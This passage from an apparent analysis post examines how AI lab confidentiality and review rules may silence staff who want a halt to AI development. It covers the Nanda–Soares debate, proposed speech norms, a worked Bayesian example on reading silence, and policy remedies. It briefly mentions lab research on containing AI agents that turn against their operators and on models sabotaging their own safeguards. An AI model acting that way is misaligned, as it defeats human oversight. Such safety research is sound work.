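Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 is a clearer example of someone leaving in order to speak. As Turner recalls it, Hinton wanted to warn about AI without having to consider how his words affected Google's interests. Even without a rule against speaking, a considerate employee may hold back criticism because he thinks he owes that to the company while it pays him.

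### Whose accounts are missing

Most people who have described these limits in detail did so when the company had little power over them. Brundage was days from leaving, Carlsmith had not yet started, and the commenter who remembered being afraid had already left. Nanda and the Anthropic employee wrote while still employed, and they describe fairly mild limits. The limits may be mild for most people, but employees under harsher ones would be less likely to write about them, so the public would see much the same posts either way.

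The current staff who have made harsher complaints did so anonymously. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026) reports that one of the DeepMind employees who spoke to the Washington Post argued that the public has a right to know about such an important and fast-changing technology, and that disclosure is often the only way people learn about harm. Anonymity protects the speaker, but readers can't tell how senior the person is or whether they work on safety.

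Communications staff could describe what they cut and why, but seldom do. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped DeepMind shape its public message in the years after ChatGPT's release, announced in late 2025 that he had quit. In TIME's *He Did PR for Zuckerberg, Musk and Google*, he says of his career, "I only told half the story." He means the optimistic stories he told for several technology companies, not what DeepMind let its researchers publish.

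A researcher's silence doesn't prove censorship. Nanda declined to call publicly for a ban partly because he thought he would lose influence, but also because he didn't believe a ban was politically achievable. He asked readers to consider that he might disagree with them before concluding that he was corrupt. Someone who keeps quiet for both reasons may not know which matters more.

The accounts also don't identify any particular finding that a reviewer removed, and confidentiality would often prevent the writers from doing so. Current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter in June 2024, which asked companies to let people raise concerns about risk publicly. They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how adequate their protective measures are (reported in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google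 DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

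## Whether public discussion of alignment suffers

A researcher loses very little by leaving a remark out of a podcast, but some people argue that such omissions do a lot of harm to everyone else. In their account, the people who know most about the dangers hold back part of what they think, and outsiders, including politicians, take the silence as reassurance. Neither worried staff nor the public learn how many people at the labs share the worry. Governments then make policy based on a false picture of what people inside the labs believe.

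The first step has reasonable support, at least for interviews. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. His three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a good position to hear this, though it is one departing employee's impression. The second step has much less support. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a global halt, said several elected officials, whom he did not name, had remarked to him that no lab staff were asking the world to stop everyone, themselves included.

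### Three norms for worried staff

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau make the argument in the 2025 LessWrong post that prompted Neel Nanda's account of interview permission. The post is about people who join a lab to reduce extinction risk and privately think an international ban on superintelligence would be better than the current race.

Bagiński and Buteau's first norm is that lab staff who would support rules stopping all the labs at once should say so in public, clearly enough that colleagues and outsiders can tell. They can do this without resigning or calling the race insane. Bagiński and Buteau compare them with Americans who supported nuclear arms control while their country kept its arsenal. Under the second norm, staff with influence should get their lab to allow such statements without official retaliation, and say publicly if they fail. Under the third, everyone else who worries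 about AI should praise people who join a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

Bagiński and Buteau use the stag hunt, a model from game theory, to explain why a statement matters even when no ban is expected soon. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch the stag only by working together, and each will settle for a rabbit unless he expects the others to join him. Similarly, a researcher who says she would support a halt gives other researchers a reason to expect that they wouldn't be alone in supporting one.

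One commenter called the third norm a threat, and another expected it to create peer pressure towards extreme statements. Buteau answered that withholding respect is not a threat, and that the post never asked anyone to say something they didn't believe. But the norm could still weaken the evidence he wants. A lab employee's call for a halt is persuasive largely because she has little to gain from it. If friends reward such calls and treat silence as suspect, some employees will call for a halt to keep their friends, and a politician would be right to discount what they say.

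### What Nanda and Soares disagree about

Nanda first objected that many safety staff disagree with a halt and don't call for one for that reason. He didn't think alignment was so hard that every current plan was doomed. He said he would be shocked if anyone could get more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, to back a halt publicly. Even if half of all safety staff said stronger things than their companies did, he thought, many others would sincerely disagree, so politicians would hear much the same disagreement they hear now. Soares agreed that 50 would be hard to reach, but thought 12 respected people inside one lab might be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what the head of the lab could say.

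Nanda and Soares also disagreed about influence. Nanda expected a public call for a halt either to go unnoticed or to annoy people whose cooperation he needs, such as engineers who could adopt safer training methods and executives who make major decisions. Soares accepted that staying quiet to keep that cooperation might be right for a particular researcher, but he doubted that it was right for all of them, because world leaders who look to the labs for a warning would then not get one.

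Alex Turner's campaign at DeepMind is a partial test of whether staff can change a company's decisions from inside. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner, still a research scientist there, said he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's contract with the Pentagon. Google signed it anyway. This was a hard case because a large government contract involves far more of Google's interests than the choice of a training method, which is the sort of decision Nanda hopes to affect.

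Soares's most serious charge is that a researcher who accepts the limits lends her employer credibility. Labs justify dangerous work partly by pointing to their alignment research. If she describes promising results on a podcast but isn't allowed to add that she wishes the race would stop, listeners will think the scientists have things under control. He called this "alignmentwashing". He was asking only for a friendly aside before or after the technical part, not a two-hour denunciation of the industry.

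Nanda advised audiences to assume that company speakers hold something back, but this doesn't help listeners much, because they can't tell whether the missing part is a fear of extinction or a complaint about the computing budget. He acknowledged a real downside here and thought it worth accepting.

Nanda and Soares came closest to agreement on internal memos. Nanda suggested writing a memo that makes the case for a halt and sharing it widely inside the company, or posting frightening examples of current AI behaviour in popular internal channels. The people who build the models would see them, with little risk of a bad headline. Soares thought that for a researcher with a low profile, an honest attempt at this was probably even better than speaking publicly. But only the researcher's colleagues would learn from a memo how worried she is, because politicians won't read it.

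The remaining disagreement is partly about what a public statement is for. Nanda judges it as an attempt to get a policy adopted, so he cares a great deal that the policy probably won't happen. Soares treats it as a report of what an expert believes, and thinks governments would act a little more sanely if they heard such reports, even if no one agreed to a halt.

Nanda and Soares also draw different conclusions about a lab that withdraws a researcher's permission to give interviews over a friendly aside. Nanda thinks large, cautious companies behave this way, and that it reveals little about the departments that decide how to train a model. Soares thinks the researcher should contest the first warning, since it might come from bureaucratic habit. If the company stands by it, he thinks she would do better to leave and give that as her reason. Nanda doubts that even mass resignations would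 hurt a lab much, because the lab could present ordinary work on making models follow instructions as alignment research.

Another commenter, who had signed several open letters on AI risk, worried that early calls for a pause use up political will that would be more valuable later, when there is stronger evidence of misaligned systems. The reply was that an expert can say a coordinated halt would be better than a race without saying when it should begin. That works as a statement of belief, but a newspaper may not distinguish it from a call for an immediate halt.

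### How much a reader can infer from silence

The damage depends on what readers assume. In an invented example, a lab employs 100 safety staff, and a reader thinks it equally likely that 30 or only 5 of them favour a halt. If half of those in favour would say so publicly, she should expect 15 posts if 30 favour a halt and 2.5 if 5 do. If only one in twenty would, because of the lab's rules or fear of colleagues, she should expect 1.5 or 0.25.

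She looks and finds no posts. If people post independently of one another, the Poisson formula gives the chance of this as e^−m, where m is the expected number of posts. In the restricted lab, that chance is about 22% if 30 staff favour a halt and 78% if 5 do. She initially thought the two equally likely, so the chance that 30 favour it is now 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.78), or about 22%. A reader who wrongly assumes that half would speak calculates the chance of no posts as about three in ten million with 30 supporters and 8% with 5, so she considers the larger group extremely unlikely.

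The table gives each reader's estimate of the chance that 30 staff favour a halt, including their estimate if one or two posts appear.

| Posts seen | Reader who knows that one in twenty would post | Reader who assumes that half would post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.0004% |
| One | 63% | 0.002% |
| Two | 91% | 0.01% |

One reader takes two posts as evidence that worry is probably widespread, while another concludes from the same posts that hardly anyone else shares it.

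A reader can avoid this mistake without knowing the rules. If she thinks the two rates of speaking are equally likely, silence leaves her at about 21%, because silence is itself a sign that people are holding back. Nanda's advice to audiences therefore does some good, but it can't restore the lost information. If 30 staff do favour a halt, silence has moved even the well-informed reader from 50% to 22%, away from the truth. Had staff been able to speak freely, she would probably have seen a dozen or more posts and been nearly certain.

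The assumption that staff decide independently whether to publish is doubtful, since they are influenced by what their colleagues do. One outspoken post may prompt several more, and a long period without any may only mean that nobody wanted to go first.

### What lab staff have actually said

One commenter on Bagiński and Buteau's post supported a global ban or pause and said they had often told people so in conversation but perhaps never in public writing. The commenter named no employer, so the comment may have nothing to do with a lab's rules, but it shows how a view can go unrecorded until somebody asks. The Anthropic employee who backed a moratorium thought it had about a 70% chance of being an improvement, and was much more pessimistic about one that didn't cover hardware and better algorithms.

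The disagreement Nanda described was there too. An OpenAI employee thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny. This person opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power accumulate until the pause ended, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Some commenters counted the OpenAI colleague who wished labs could coordinate not to race as a supporter of stopping, but Nanda pointed out that someone opposed to any government ban could have written the same sentence.

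By September 2026, outsiders had much less reason to think the labs were calm. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. Anthropic added that a real pause would need several companies in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could verify.

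These warnings also cast doubt on the argument's last step. Axios reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A government that reasons this way already has enough information about how worried the researchers are. More testimony might still help with officials who suspect the warnings are marketing, like the New York legislator Alex Bores, who complained that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Staff are more credible than their company, provided nobody thinks the company approved the message.

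Pachocki is a senior leader, so his freedom to write is weak evidence that junior researchers have the same freedom. Others gave their bluntest warnings when they left. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, called the race "a very risky gamble" after leaving the company. This pattern would appear if employment keeps people quiet, but also if the most frightened people are the ones who leave.

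Public discussion of technical research seems to suffer less. Anthropic and OpenAI both run websites for informal alignment work that is shorter and rougher than a paper. Someone suggested that DeepMind do the same, and mentioned Google's publication restrictions as a possible obstacle. A member of DeepMind's alignment team replied that the team mostly posts such work directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a separate site would mainly help the company's reputation. The team has since started a Substack, and its recent forum posts include a plan for containing AI agents that turn against their operators and tests of whether models would sabotage their own safeguards. These examples don't show how much work goes unpublished, but they suggest that the companies' rules are more likely to hold back opinions than experiments.

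Nobody appears to have published a count of lab authors' forum posts over time. The posts are public, so someone could count them, but they would have to allow for growing staffs, authors who change employer, and work that moves to company sites. Even a fall in posts per researcher would not show why researchers were posting less.

Surveys could get closer to the answer. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's survey of its own staff, in which over half expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff. The main findings concern progress and jobs. Two more questions, on whether respondents favour a halt and whether they would say so publicly, would have provided real figures for the two numbers invented in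 the example.

### Other reasons for a thin record

Writing a forum post takes time that researchers could spend on experiments. DeepMind's alignment team let nearly two years pass between major summaries of its work on the forum, though it published a good deal in that time. Researchers may also prefer to share results on a company site, at a conference, or in a message to the few people who need them.

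Some researchers hold back results because they think publishing them is dangerous. One LessWrong post urged people to publish no AI research at all, arguing that it mostly speeds up the development of more capable systems. A commenter replied, using assumed numbers, that if safety researchers are few, all of them together might speed up capabilities by less than 10% even if they worked only on that, while an end to publishing might slow safety work by half. If those figures are right, secrecy is a poor default, though it may be right for a particular result. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic decide whether to release its unpublished safety work, or that researchers choose projects they can safely share.

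Caution about publicly calling for a halt is also common among people outside the labs. An Effective Altruism Forum post accused the AI safety community in general of privately wanting AGI progress to stop while publicly backing milder policies, for fear of looking extreme. If that is right, much of this silence would remain even if labs had better rules.

Former staff can stay silent even after a restriction is lifted. When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement terms in 2024, few announced it, and some LessWrong readers suspected that many were still bound. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, replied that she had since heard from about half a dozen people she had spoken to earlier, and that OpenAI had released all of them. A former employee explained that most people don't want their name attached to a controversy, and that most don't want to criticise an old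 employer anyway. These readers had inferred too much restriction from the silence, the opposite of the mistake that Soares fears.

### What each remedy would fix

Both readers and staff would benefit if AI companies published their review policies. Readers who knew that a company reviews papers but not comments could interpret a lack of comments from its staff more accurately. Employees who avoid a subject because their colleagues do might discover that no rule covers it. Publishing a strict policy wouldn't make it less strict, but people could at least argue about its actual terms.

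A contract exception for safety criticism, like the one in Anthropic's scaling policy, removes the threat of a lawsuit over opinions. It doesn't change the rules on confidentiality or interview permission. It helps most if the company, not the employee, has to show that a remark falls outside the exception, because otherwise cautious employees will treat every doubtful case as forbidden.

Fixed review deadlines address drafts that sit in a queue until they are out of date. A lab could, for instance, let an author publish after 14 days unless a reviewer had refused in writing and given a reason. If no written reason were required, a hurried reviewer could refuse just before the deadline. A deadline also wouldn't limit a deliberate embargo, such as the six months DeepMind reportedly imposes on "strategic" papers, unless the policy covered embargoes too.

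Better disclaimers would take almost no effort to write. "Reviewers removed one result as confidential and asked for no other changes" gives readers far more information than a line saying that the company saw the post. But reviewers might respond by making their suggestions earlier and informally, where no disclaimer would record them. Disclaimers also wouldn't show what the author cut before anyone else read the draft.

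None of these changes would protect a researcher who fears her colleagues' opinion of her. An anonymous survey run by an outside body would let her give her view without being identified. A joint letter could go further if its organisers withheld the names until, say, 50 people had signed, because nobody would have to be the first to sign publicly.
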